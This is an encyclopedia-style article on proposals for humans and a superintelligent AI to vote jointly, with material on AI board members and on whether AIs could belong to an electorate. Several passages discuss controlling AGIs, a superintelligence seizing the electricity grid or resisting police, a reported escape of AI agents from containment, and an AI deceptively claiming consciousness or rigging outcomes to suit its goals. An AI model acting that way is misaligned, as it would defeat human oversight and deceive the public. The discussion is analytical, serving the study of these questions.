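# Joint voting by humans and a superintelligent AI on collective decisions

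## What a joint vote would be

Joint voting by humans and a superintelligent AI is a proposed way of making public decisions in which an AI casts its own ballot alongside human citizens. It combines direct democracy, in which citizens vote on policies themselves rather than through representatives, with a hypothetical superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

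A joint vote is a binding collective decision in which humans and at least one AI each cast votes of their own. Opinion polls and consultations do not count, because a government may ignore their results. Software that fills in a ballot on somebody's behalf is not casting a vote of its own. The electorate, or demos, is the set of beings entitled to take part in a collective decision. This definition uses "beings" rather than "people" to leave open whether an AI could belong to the demos.

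Total democracy is a scheme that puts all public questions to a joint vote. No known source uses the phrase in this sense, so it is a label here rather than an established term. The closest published ideas have other names. Lebrun, in *The Artificial Voter*, asks under what conditions an AI should receive voting power in politics, and calls this "algorithmic enfranchisement". The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a civilisation, the Culture, that settles its politics by referendums open to humans and machines, and set out the rules in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994).

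No superintelligence exists. The AI systems of October 2026 beat skilled humans at a growing number of tasks, but none does so in virtually all domains, and researchers disagree about when one might. Some people nevertheless treat joint voting as a practical question. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and attacked outside computer systems, which made a loss of human control seem less remote. An AI already has a vote in one institution. *First in the Region* (2025) announced that Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has a digital board member with voting rights. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, although that is different from voting alongside one.

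### Total democracy and absolute democracy

"Absolute democracy" is an older term for majority rule without constitutional limits. Under it, a bare majority can decide anything, including what rights the minority keeps, and no question requires a supermajority (a threshold set higher than half). Edmund Burke objected to this idea in the ideology of the French Revolution, warning that a democratic majority can oppress the minority cruelly whenever strong divisions prevail (*Edmund Burke on how the Majority Oppresses the Minority*, Liberty Fund). *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes how modern liberal democracy addresses this concern by combining majority rule with protection for minority rights, but argues for keeping limits on the majority few.

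Total democracy, unlike absolute democracy, is defined by how many questions go to a vote and who takes part. A country could put every tax, budget and treaty to a joint vote while its constitution forbade any vote to abolish free speech, which would make it a total democracy but not an absolute one. An all-human electorate with no constitution would be an absolute democracy even though no AI voted.

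If "all public questions" includes the constitution itself, voters can repeal its protections by the same majority that sets a parking charge, unless the scheme makes some changes harder than others. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) addresses this problem in a different proposal for AI-assisted direct democracy and concludes that it would need separate mechanisms for laws of different orders, with a constitution that is hard to change. A total democracy would need the same, and the rules on the AI's own vote would be obvious candidates for protection.

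### Four roles an AI can have in a decision

Most writing on AI and voting concerns systems that don't vote. For example, *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), a handbook, summarises a chapter on three uses of AI in collective choice, none of which gives the AI a vote: finding out what voters prefer, helping them delegate their votes, and designing the voting rules. An AI can play four different roles in a decision: adviser, delegate, aggregator or voter.

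In the least contentious role, the AI is an adviser that informs citizens, who then vote. Participants at a workshop on AI for democracy broadly agreed that AI works best when it supports human decisions rather than making them. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* gives examples of such support, including translating citizens' views into policy analysis and clarifying debate. An adviser has no vote, but one that a million people trust might sway far more votes than any voter could cast.

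A delegate casts a citizen's vote for them. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) gives the fullest picture of how this might work. It proposes "voting avatars" and describes a day in the life of one. A central authority authenticates the avatar and sends out a political agenda each morning. The avatar searches the internet for opinions, consults influential avatars, and prepares a vote on each item, which it revises as the debate goes on. It has learned its owner's views from the votes she casts directly every month, her emails and social media, and conversations after it made a poor choice. She can ignore the agenda or step in. In Lavi's similar model, every citizen has an AI agent that votes according to its owner's preferences, and the owner decides how much freedom to give it.

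An AI that advises a citizen on how to vote can easily become a delegate that votes for them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a system that helps a citizen decide, but that "wouldn't even need to consult you" where past behaviour makes the answer clear. Delegates don't change the number of votes, since a million citizens with a million delegates still have a million votes. A delegate is also meant to follow its owner's preferences, and has malfunctioned if it votes against them.

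An aggregator turns many citizens' views into one result. The online platform Polis, used so far for consultation, is a working example. Participants write short statements and mark other people's with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". From these responses, an algorithm infers which participants resemble each other, then picks out statements supported by people who otherwise have little in common. More recent methods use a language model to write candidate statements for the whole group and predict how each participant would rate them. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reviews these techniques and supports them as aids to self-understanding, but calls their use for binding decisions "dangerously misguided". It argues that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure that measures it. Each tool builds in a choice about what counts as representative,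 and a different choice would yield a different "will of the people".

Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), mentioned by Grandi and also by Revel and Pénigaud, describes an extreme form of aggregation. A computer named Multivac selects one citizen, interviews them briefly, and uses the answers and all its other data to determine who will run the country. Multivac replaces the vote count, which gives it enormous power but no vote.

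An AI that votes in its own right casts a ballot that does not stand in for anyone else's. Lebrun asks about this role, the machines of the Culture have it, and it is the only one that makes a vote joint. It requires only that the ballot follow from the AI's own assessment of the question and not from the instructions or predicted wishes of particular citizens. It does not assume that the AI is conscious.

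The AI's role determines whether its disagreement appears in the vote count. Suppose every human favours a measure that the AI judges to be bad. If the AI is a voter, there is one vote against. If it is an adviser, it may argue against the measure, but the count shows no opposition. The count also shows none if the AI is a delegate or an aggregator working as designed, since its task is to register what the humans want.

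### The standard example

Suppose one million human voters and one AI decide a yes-or-no question by simple majority, and each casts one vote. That makes 1,000,001 ballots, so a tie is impossible and 500,001 votes win. The AI's ballot changes the result only if the humans split exactly 500,000 to 500,000.

So equal votes would give even a superintelligence very little formal say. Anyone who hopes it would improve public decisions, or fears it would take them over, must assume it has more than one vote or some influence besides its vote.

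### Six choices that fix a scheme

The standard example specifies who votes, how many votes the AI has and what majority a measure needs. A real scheme would also have to specify which questions the vote covers, who drafts the options and who can withdraw the AI's vote. These choices interact, and some combinations that look harmless are harmful.

A joint vote needs a rule for who can take part. In the Culture, any human or machine that can reasonably claim to be affected by the outcome may vote on a local matter. A real scheme might admit a single named AI system alongside existing citizens, or any system that passes some test. It would also need to define what counts as one voter, because software can be copied, and an AI with a thousand copies that each receive a ballot would in effect have a thousand votes.

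Deciding how many votes the AI should openly have means setting its voting weight, the number or share of votes that a participant holds. Weight is a poor guide to voting power, which is the probability that a participant's vote changes the outcome. Under majority rule, an AI with just over half of the votes would decide every outcome, so it would have all the voting power. Banks chose the simplest rule for the Culture, "all citizens have one vote", although its most advanced machines are vastly more intelligent than its humans.

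A joint vote could cover the decisions of a single institution or every collective decision. Kazakhstan's AI director votes on the business of one fund, which according to Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, includes strategic and financial decisions. Total democracy is the other extreme, and many humans may not vote in it. Grandi mentions a direct electronic vote in Madrid on renovating a major square, in which only 8% of eligible voters took part. An AI could vote on every item without getting tired or bored. If the AI in the standard example has 100,000 votes instead of one, it holds about 9% of the total at full turnout. If human turnout falls to the Madrid level, 80,000 people vote, and the AI has a majority of more than 55% under the same rules. Designers of a scheme that covers all questions therefore need to estimate how many humans will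 vote on a dull one before they set the AI's weight.

The required majority matters just as much. Under a two-thirds rule, the standard example needs 666,668 votes in favour. If the vote must be unanimous, the AI has a veto, but so does each of the million humans, so little would pass. A designer could also require two majorities, one of all ballots and one of human ballots. In the standard example, the AI's vote would then have no effect, since any measure with 500,001 human votes already meets both conditions. If the AI's vote carried more weight, the AI could block measures that humans narrowly favour, but it could never pass one that a majority of humans had not approved.

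Somebody also has to write the question. In Grandi's story, an elected government, supported by an elected bureaucracy, sets the agenda of debates and votes. In the Culture, anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time. Who writes the question matters because most policy problems do not start out as yes-or-no questions. Revel and Pénigaud make this point about opinion polls, which collect constrained answers to questions that someone chose how to frame. An AI that drafts every option and casts no vote could well shape policy more than an AI that votes on options written by humans, and a measure of its influence based only on ballots would miss this.

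Among the possible objections to enfranchising an AI, Lebrun lists the demand that legitimate power be accountable through "rights to revocation and justification". An AI that votes as a delegate can meet this demand easily, since the owner can overrule it, but it is much less clear who should be able to revoke the vote of an AI that votes in its own right. If the company that runs the AI can suspend its vote at will, the company has some influence over how it votes. If the whole electorate decides, the AI takes part in the ballot on its own removal, which matters little if it has one vote but a great deal if it has half a million. Letting only the humans decide avoids both problems, but it gives the AI a vote on terms that no human citizen would accept, making it more like an officeholder than a citizen. If nobody can withdraw the vote, a mistake in granting it is permanent.

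## What has been proposed and tried

Few published proposals give an AI a vote of its own, and those that do settle only some of these six choices. Two researchers in Turku, Finland, who want to prevent conflict between humans and machines, wrote the most detailed proposal. In practice, software has come closest to voting on company boards, but accounts of what it did there are incomplete and sometimes contradictory.

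### AIs as equal citizens

In *Democracy and Artificial General Intelligence*, Kontio and Salmi (2024) propose controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI) through the institutions that already restrain humans, so that neither AGIs nor humans gain much from conflict. An AGI is a hypothetical AI that can handle the full range of tasks that humans can. The AGIs in their proposal also have drives and set their own goals, which could clash with human goals, and they would compete with humans for the same resources. Much of the earlier discussion favoured fail-safe mechanisms inside the machine.

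Under Kontio and Salmi's proposal, AGIs would be equal members of society, with the same rights, limits and obligations as humans despite their different abilities. They would face punishment if they broke the law. Prison may mean little to a machine, so Kontio and Salmi suggest denying it resources or status, or physically limiting what it can do. *A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence* (Salmi, 2022), an earlier version of the idea, also suggests cutting its electricity.

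The other main restraint is shared ownership of the most important resources. Members would agree democratically on how to divide them, which would make it hard for any one member to take them all. Salmi suggests this could mean tight control of electricity and communication networks. An AGI that wanted more electricity for its computers would have to win support for its claim.

Each member has one vote, and the members elect leaders for a fixed period. The proposal is a joint vote but not a total democracy, because the elected leaders make most of the decisions. Salmi would also let AGIs serve as representatives. This could give an AGI far more influence than the right to vote, since it would have one vote in 200 on every law in a 200-seat parliament, but only one among millions in a general election.

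Although law and punishment are supposed to restrain the AGIs, Kontio and Salmi argue that the AGIs should also vote. They reason that members of a society accept its decisions only if they can take part in the discussion, and that a silenced group will not want to belong. They also draw on the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who held that force creates no right and that people need obey only legitimate powers. On this view, an authority that humans and AGIs had elected together would have a claim to the obedience of both.

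Kontio and Salmi leave open how to bring such a society about, but they list five things it needs:

- no AGI that is too powerful
- a voting system for humans and AGIs
- forums for communication
- AGIs with an understanding of human values and ethics
- legislation on the relations between members and the allocation of resources

Salmi asks who would control the forums. Today the owner of a social media platform can amplify some topics and censor others, and in future the controller might be an AGI with political views. He thinks someone must guarantee impartiality and that AGIs cannot be seen as impartial, but he does not say who should guarantee it.

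Ethics is no easier to specify. Salmi gives the example of money found on a shop floor. A rule might say to hand in whatever isn't yours, though most people see nothing wrong with pocketing a one-euro coin. But if they had just heard it drop beside an elderly woman, they would ask whether it was hers. No list of rules could cover every such case, so he suggests combining a moral "sense" for simple situations with explicit rules for complex ones, such as deciding which patients receive an expensive treatment.

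The proposal also relies on AGIs having fairly stable opinions. An AGI might be able to rewrite its opinions in an instant, which would make it a poor ally in an election. Salmi assumes for the sake of argument that AGIs are more persistent than that, and adds that an AGI that kept changing its mind would lose influence, as a human politician would. This gives an AGI a reason to appear consistent, but it is less clear whether it would actually be consistent once it no longer needed allies.

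Kontio and Salmi do not settle whether copies of an AI would all be eligible to vote, or how engineers could build the personality and morality that the scheme requires. Salmi also raises the problem of where to draw the line between an AGI and a simpler AI, which any voter register would have to do. He expects AGIs to be a small minority at first but thinks humans could become one later, and with one vote each, humans would then lose their voting majority. He therefore wants laws that protect minorities, and suggests making the rules harder to change. He also mentions that the society could start as a small bubble inside a larger one, which would limit the damage if it failed.

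### Why a single superintelligence does not fit

The standard example has a single superintelligent AI, which conflicts with Kontio and Salmi's requirement that no one AGI be powerful enough to dominate humans and other AGIs. Salmi also writes that the model needs a large group of AGIs, because a single omnipotent one would be harder to control.

The number of AGIs matters because they are supposed to restrain each other. They would compete for resources and hold different views, and none would know exactly what was in another's memory. Some might do better by siding with humans than by joining the other AGIs against them. A lone AI would have no such rivals, and the law would be hard to enforce against it. Both works point out that an individual or small group in a human democracy cannot resist the police, but a superintelligence might be able to.

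Giving the superintelligence only one vote does not solve this, because the requirement covers every kind of power. For example, an AI that could seize the electricity grid would be too powerful even with one vote.

This makes the proposal close to circular as an answer to superintelligence, because it relies on democracy to control AIs that might become too powerful, but requires that none of them be too powerful. Kontio and Salmi accept that an AGI seeking total control might emerge, as human dictators have, and claim only that democracy provides more stability than the alternatives.

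Several superintelligences might hold each other in check, but humans would then depend on their staying divided, which Salmi admits is not guaranteed. The proposal makes more sense for AIs whose abilities are close enough to ours that courts and police can still restrain them. Something else would have to stop one AI from becoming far more capable than the rest.

### Two schemes that give the AI no vote of its own

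Two other proposals use AI to enable or improve collective decisions, but neither gives an AI a vote. They differ greatly in how much they leave to the AI.

In "One Person, One Bot", Lavi proposes agents that vote for their owners. She thinks direct democracy has been infeasible because nobody has time to form an opinion on every law, a problem the agents are meant to solve. She compares using such an agent to hiring a lawyer, who represents the client's interests but also brings expertise.

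An AI with no official vote might still decide a lot through agents that vote for citizens. Suppose a citizen wants cheaper housing and parliament is considering two bills that are both supposed to achieve this. Her preference does not settle which bill would work, so her agent has to judge. If a million agents run on the same underlying model, one mistake in the model's economic reasoning could move a million votes in the same direction.

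Lavi discusses three worries that would remain even if the technology worked well: populism, privacy and power. Her worry about populism includes the danger that somebody manipulates the agents. The agents would learn about the world mainly from digital media, where misinformation spreads easily, so a campaign could quickly mislead many of them. One possible remedy is to let citizens choose their agents' sources, but people who choose narrow sources would get agents with narrow information.

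Her answer on privacy is less convincing. She points out that armies and banks protect their secrets online, and that many people now share their political views openly. She also argues that citizens need anonymity mainly against powerful, antidemocratic regimes, which might not exist once her model has distributed political power. But a secret ballot also protects voters from employers, relatives and vote buyers. And if the model failed to distribute power, the agents would hold a detailed record of every citizen's politics.

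Lavi considers power the most pressing problem. Setting up the system requires central organisation, yet the system would take power away from the people at the centre. Citizens would have to elect leaders who were willing to build it and then step aside. She calls the model "paradoxical" for this reason, and her only reply is that developing it gives it at least a slight chance of adoption, which it would not otherwise have.

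Technically Exists' *Superintelligence voting*, a short and possibly tongue-in-cheek blog post, leaves far more to the AI. Voters submit ballots in any form and level of detail they like. A superintelligence then combines the ballots with all the other information it has and names the "optimal winner". The AI acts as an aggregator, much like Multivac in Asimov's story, except that everyone can submit a ballot.

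Joint voting would supposedly remove any reason to vote strategically, because the superintelligence could work out a voter's true preferences even from a dishonest ballot. However, an AI that could do this would hardly need ballots to learn what voters want.

The post also offers a proof that the method is at least as accurate as any other. Suppose some voting method X were more accurate. The superintelligence would realise this and use X to choose the winner. Its result would then be as accurate as X's, which contradicts the assumption.

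The method's main selling point is this guarantee, but the proof assumes an agreed standard of accuracy, which often doesn't exist. One candidate might have the most first choices while another would beat every rival in a two-way contest, and people disagree about which should win. The proof also assumes that the AI would use the most accurate method because it could, when it might prefer to pick a winner that suited its own goals. Technically Exists concedes that using the method before someone solves the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) would probably be disastrous for all of humanity.

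The table compares the three schemes on the six choices.

| Choice | Kontio and Salmi | Lavi | Technically Exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Humans and AGIs | Citizens, through their agents | Voters, with ballots in any form |
| Votes of the AI's own | One for each AGI | None | None, but it picks the winner |
| What the vote covers | The choice of leaders | Every legislative proposal | Elections |
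| Majority needed | Not specified | Separate rules for laws of different orders | None |
| Who writes the options | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who can withdraw the AI's role | Not specified | Each owner, for her own agent | Not specified |

If the standard example used superintelligence voting, a million humans would cast ballots and the AI would cast none, yet the AI would decide every election. An AGI in Kontio and Salmi's society would have a ballot but almost no influence through it. None of the schemes specifies who writes the options, and only Lavi makes clear who can overrule the AI. Equal rights in Kontio and Salmi's society would suggest that an AGI can lose its vote only on grounds that would also disqualify a human.

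### Software on company boards

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund, appointed a piece of software called VITAL to its board. Its press release, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), called the appointment a world first. VITAL analysed data on life science companies to find trends that people might miss, and based its assessments on the companies' financing, clinical trials, intellectual property and previous funding rounds. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* described VITAL as the sixth member of the board, with a vote on each investment like the other five.

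Later accounts disagree about VITAL's vote. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* says that VITAL earned "actual voting rights" on investment decisions. Moeslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* says that the fund did not initially give it an equal vote on all financial decisions. It adds that VITAL had not become a director under Hong Kong company law, and that the human directors treated it as a member with "observer status".

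Moeslein's account is more credible because it separates VITAL's legal position from the publicity. Deep Knowledge Ventures also had a reason to exaggerate. Its representative Charles Groome told Business Insider that the fund wanted to draw attention to developing VITAL as an independent decision maker. The fund's press release said VITAL had informed two investment decisions, but the fund had made both before it announced VITAL's appointment. They are evidence that VITAL gave advice, but no known record shows that it ever cast a deciding vote.

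Other companies have appointed AI systems as advisers without a vote. In 2024, International Holding Company, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, made an AI called Aiden Insight a non-voting board observer. It follows discussions as they happen and offers analysis and recommendations. The news outlet Fergana lists other examples, including Alicia T., an AI system that the Finnish company Tieto added to the leadership of a data division in 2016, and a humanoid robot that advises the board of the American company Realbotix.

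SKAI, the digital director at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has a stronger claim to a vote. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected it effective 26 September 2025, the day after a human director left. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM and analyses the fund's internal documents, external regulations and board decisions since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) reports SKAI's first meeting, on 17 October, where the prime minister presided and the board reviewed the fund's results for the year so far.

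SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held while it was a member, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report for 2025. The *Board of Directors* page on the fund's website still lists SKAI, alongside a director who joined in April 2026.

The board had six human members when SKAI joined, so under simple majority rule SKAI's vote would have decided any question on which they split three to three. Such a tie is far easier to imagine than one among a million voters. An eighth member joined in December but attended none of that year's remaining meetings. No known public record shows how SKAI voted or whether the humans ever split evenly.

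### Who controls SKAI's vote

It is unclear whether SKAI can lawfully vote. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person (a human being) to be a director. The fund has defended the appointment by citing a rule that its sole shareholder elects the board, but Ospanov replies that this rule does not change who is eligible.

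He also notes that SKAI cannot sign the ballots used in absentee voting, so a person has to sign for it. In absentee voting, members return ballots without meeting, and the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 this way. People also upload SKAI's documents and set up its participation in meetings. Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their duties, and a court might decide that SKAI's operators are helping it do so.

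The consequences could be expensive, because the board approves bond issues, large borrowings and purchases of stakes in other companies. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to consider getting a written promise of compensation in case a court overturns a decision because of SKAI's involvement.

People can control SKAI's vote by writing its prompts as well as by signing its ballot. Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst whom Fergana interviewed, notes that people write the prompts, which tell SKAI what to assess, and predicts that the wording will stay secret. A language model may well make different recommendations depending on whether its instructions stress profit, jobs or government policy, so anyone trying to establish whose view SKAI's vote expressed would need to see those instructions.

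SKAI also runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the companies in the fund's portfolio. The board is supposed to supervise the fund's management, yet SKAI can read only the documents the fund provides and cannot sign its own ballot. Few people would call a human director independent under those conditions.

The fund has described SKAI inconsistently. It presented SKAI as a "digital independent member", and its notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange also called it an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its sustainability report, counts four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI only as a member. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* calls it a platform that improves analysis for the board, which fits an adviser with a vote.

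SKAI's record provides very little evidence about a superintelligence, because people choose what SKAI reads and the government can replace SKAI when electing a new board. A superintelligence might rely on reasoning that no director could check, and it might have ways to get what it wanted after losing a vote. SKAI's seat on a board of seven, with humans handling the paperwork, does not test either possibility.

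If the fund published each director's position before and after hearing SKAI's analysis, outsiders could see how often the humans changed their minds, which would still give some evidence of SKAI's influence. An AI with one of seven votes has a majority whenever it persuades three other directors. Samruk-Kazyna is also building a set of AI assistants for its portfolio companies and aims to have AI support up to 70% of decisions within two years. Those assistants could have a large effect without holding board seats.

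### Votes in blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a body whose rules run as computer code on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, so that it can operate without a central authority. Members submit proposals, for example to fund a project or change a rule, and programs called smart contracts can carry out the decisions automatically. Lavi suggests that combining DAOs with AI agents could be a route to her form of direct democracy. She notes that DAOs have mostly served groups that have little interest in the state or are even hostile to it.

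This setting could remove the human intermediary on whom SKAI depends, because software could submit a vote directly and a smart contract could release the money without an official's approval. If members lent an AI their votes and could take them back, it would be a delegate, like the agents in One Person, One Bot. An AI that held its own voting rights could be removed only if the code included a way to do so.

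## Whether an AI could belong to the electorate

A blockchain organisation can admit any voter that its code allows, and people who dislike the result can stay out. A state, however, makes rules for everyone in its territory, so it needs a principled reason to give some a vote and not others. Most democratic theorists look for that reason in how a decision relates to a would-be voter, and their debate centres on two principles.

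The all-affected principle holds that those a decision affects should have a say in it, while the all-subjected principle holds that those it binds should. If a country dams a river and dries out farms across the border, the foreign farmers have a claim to a say under the first principle but not the second, because the country's laws do not bind them.

Theorists developed both principles with humans in mind. In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) apply them to AI. They assume that an AI should have a vote if it resembles humans in every way relevant to democracy, and ask which resemblances are relevant.

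### Whether decisions affect a superintelligence

An argument from the all-affected principle needs four premises:

1. Anyone with the right kind of interests should have a say in decisions that affect them.
2. The superintelligence has interests.
3. Its interests are of the right kind.
4. The decision affects those interests.

If the AI has interests, public decisions would affect some of them. A parliament could tax its electricity, restrict what it may do or order its operator to switch it off. But a decision about the age at which children start school might not affect the AI. Unless the principle covers very remote effects, it supports giving the AI a say on only some questions, which is less than total democracy requires.

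Whether the AI has interests depends on what counts as an interest. The philosopher John Basl uses the term "teleo interests" for interests that something has simply because it is organised towards a goal. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg accept that existing AI could have teleo interests. But viruses have them too, and nobody wants to give viruses the vote, so Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that the all-affected principle must cover only psychological interests, which belong to beings with some kind of mental life.

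Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, so an AI could be superintelligent without being conscious. The argument therefore depends on whether the AI is conscious.

### Whether the law binds a superintelligence

Under the all-subjected principle, an AI seems to qualify for the electorate as long as the law binds it, but theorists disagree about what it means to be bound by law.

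Some say that the law binds those whom the state can coerce. On this reading, an AI that the state could shut down might have a claim to a vote, but would lose it if it became too powerful for any police force to restrain. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg reject the coercion reading on other grounds. They argue that a legal system may not need coercion, and that coercion is a way of affecting someone, so the principle of giving a vote to everyone bound by the law would become hard to distinguish from that of giving one to everyone affected by a decision.

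On another reading, the law binds anyone who has legal duties. Having legal duties requires legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights or duties. Lawmakers can give this status to almost anything, and rivers in India and New Zealand have it. A state could therefore qualify today's AI for the electorate by statute, or exclude an unpopular group of humans by denying them legal personality. This makes the reading a poor test of who should vote, because a principle of inclusion is supposed to limit what the state may do.

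A stricter version adds that a voter must be able to comply with the law, which rules out rivers. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg cite a study of self-driving vehicles and Dutch traffic law, which found compliance hard to guarantee because the rules conflict and are often vague. They still expected stronger AI to be able to comply. A superintelligence would understand the law better than any human lawyer, so it could comply, whether or not it chose to.

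The most demanding reading comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that every legal system claims legitimate authority, meaning a right to be obeyed. Only a being that can recognise such a right can be subject to the claim. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg illustrate this by comparing obedience to the law with not jumping off tall buildings. People avoid jumping out of prudence, whereas those who obey the law because it is the law accept its authority as a reason. An AI that obeyed only to avoid losing computing power as a fine would also be acting out of prudence, without accepting the law's authority.

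Many humans obey the law out of habit or fear, and they keep their votes. Those who hold that voters must recognise the law's authority can reply that only the capacity to recognise it is required, which these people have. But it would be very hard to check whether an AI had this capacity, because a superintelligence could write a flawless essay on why the law deserves obedience without believing it.

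### Patients and agents

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argue that both principles contain hidden conditions about what a voter must be like. Their full account has three conditions:

- **Relation:** the decisions must affect or bind the voter.
- **Patiency:** the voter must have interests that count morally.
- **Agency:** the voter must be capable of intentional political action or judgment.

One account of patiency, descended from Immanuel Kant, requires autonomy, the capacity to set goals and act on them. Kim Angell uses a similar idea to explain why tourists and children do not vote. On his account, only an interest in leading an autonomous life entitles someone to a vote. An AI that could form and revise a plan for its life would probably qualify.

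Young children and some people with intellectual disabilities lack autonomy, so requiring it would imply that their interests don't deserve political consideration, which is hard to believe. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore prefer an account based on consciousness. On this account, children and many animals count as moral patients, and an AI would too if it had conscious experiences.

Agency has to be a separate condition from consciousness because a machine could have conscious experiences without being able to make political judgments. Such a machine would qualify for the electorate if the all-affected principle were the only test. If the all-subjected principle were the only test, a machine might qualify because it reasons well about morality, even if it experiences nothing.

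Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg exclude both machines by considering the purpose of each principle. The all-affected principle is meant to give people control over decisions that affect them, and only agents can exercise control. The all-subjected principle is meant to protect freedom, and only patients have an interest in being free. So under either principle, a voter must be both a patient and an agent.

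The claim about freedom is easier to dispute. An AI with no experiences could still have long-term plans that a law could obstruct. If freedom is just the ability to carry out plans, the AI has some freedom to lose. But obstructing someone's plans seems to wrong them only if it is bad for them. Otherwise, switching off a chess program mid-game would wrong the program. This makes the consciousness condition plausible, though someone who values autonomy for its own sake could reject it.

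They are sceptical but leave the question open. They think AI could easily have the right relation to public decisions, but find it "far less clear" that AI will ever be an agent or a patient in the required sense.

### Four test cases

The table shows how the three conditions apply to three imagined AIs and a young child. The AI in the third row is assumed to be conscious and able to reason morally.

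| Case | Relation | Patiency | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI with no experiences | Yes, if it has legal duties | No | Possibly | No vote |
| Sentient AI that cannot weigh reasons | Yes | Yes | No | No vote, but its interests count |
| AI that can leave the jurisdiction | While it stays | Yes | Yes | A vote while it stays |
| Young human child | Yes | Yes | Not yet | No vote yet |

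The most important case here is a capable AI with no experiences, because a superintelligence could well be like this. It might give better reasons for its vote than any human, yet no outcome would be good or bad for it. Someone could still want it to vote because of what it knows, but that is different from claiming that the AI is owed a vote.

A sentient AI that cannot weigh reasons resembles many animals. A vote would not protect it, because it could not work out which option served its interests. If officials inferred its vote from its behaviour, they would in effect be casting the vote themselves. A guardian or a welfare law would help it more.

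An AI that can leave the country is harder to judge. Humans who could emigrate still vote, but moving is expensive for them, so they usually have to live with the results. An AI on rented servers might vote to cut spending on the electricity grid and move abroad before the first power cut. Under the all-subjected principle, it would lose its claim to a vote when it left, but by then it would already have voted. A state could require the AI to keep its operations and assets in the country for some years before and after voting. Even then, an AI running in six countries at once might be subject to the laws of all six, and so have a claim to vote in each.

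Children have interests but cannot vote, so having interests is not enough to earn a vote. Unlike a sentient AI that cannot weigh reasons, a child will probably grow into an agent who can, and until then usually has parents who vote and care about its interests. An AI that will never be able to weigh reasons could be excluded forever, so it would need some other lasting protection.

Children also expose a weakness in using agency as a test for the vote. A clever fifteen-year-old may reason better than many adults, but states set a minimum age and rarely examine adults' reasoning. It can look unfair to demand proof of agency from an AI when human adults rarely have to provide it. One good reason not to test adults is that governments could use the tests to disenfranchise their opponents. This worry is weaker for AIs, because a test applied only to them would not take a vote away from any human.

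### Moral status without a vote

Children have moral status but cannot vote, and an entity can have legal rights without having moral status or a vote. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on US personhood bills, points out that corporations can own property, sign contracts and be liable for harm, but cannot vote. Proof that an AI was conscious would be a strong reason not to mistreat it, but would not show that it should have a vote.

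Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued for giving advanced AIs some of the rights that corporations have. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), they think it could be useful for such AIs to own property and enter contracts, so that the legal system can hold them accountable. An AI with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, even if it has no feelings. If it owns the money or computing power, a court can take them away, which gives the AI a reason to obey the law.

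This argument doesn't extend to political rights, because a fine can deter an AI that owns property whether or not the AI can vote. AI Frontiers also treats political rights separately, and suggests that lawmakers who fear AI political power could ban only AI voting, rather than all legal status for AIs. One risk it raises is that a company could create many voters by copying an AI.

The same article suggests that voting might align AI agents with human norms of civic duty. It offers no evidence for this, and the incentive seems weaker than that of owning property. An AI with money has something to lose by breaking the law, but in the standard example, an AI that lost its vote would lose only one ballot in 1,000,001. A vote with enough weight to matter to the AI would be a better incentive, but it would also give the AI much more power over humans.

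Giving an AI property rights would be politically risky even if it were banned from voting, because it could grow rich and use its wealth to gain influence.

### Voting rights under uncertainty

Nobody knows whether an AI could be conscious. Some experts think the right computation would be enough, while others think consciousness requires biology. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that an AI with inner experience would arrive within ten years. It adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

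Research on how AI systems work internally has not settled whether they have experiences either. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published research on structures in its model that resemble emotions and influence the model's behaviour. The researchers cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. A superintelligence's testimony would also be weak evidence, because an AI that wanted a vote would have a reason to claim experiences whether or not it had them.

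A state deciding under this uncertainty could err by denying a say to a being with a real claim to one, or by giving political power to a machine that has nothing at stake. The harm from wrongly granting a vote depends on the vote's weight, and would be very small for a single vote among a million.

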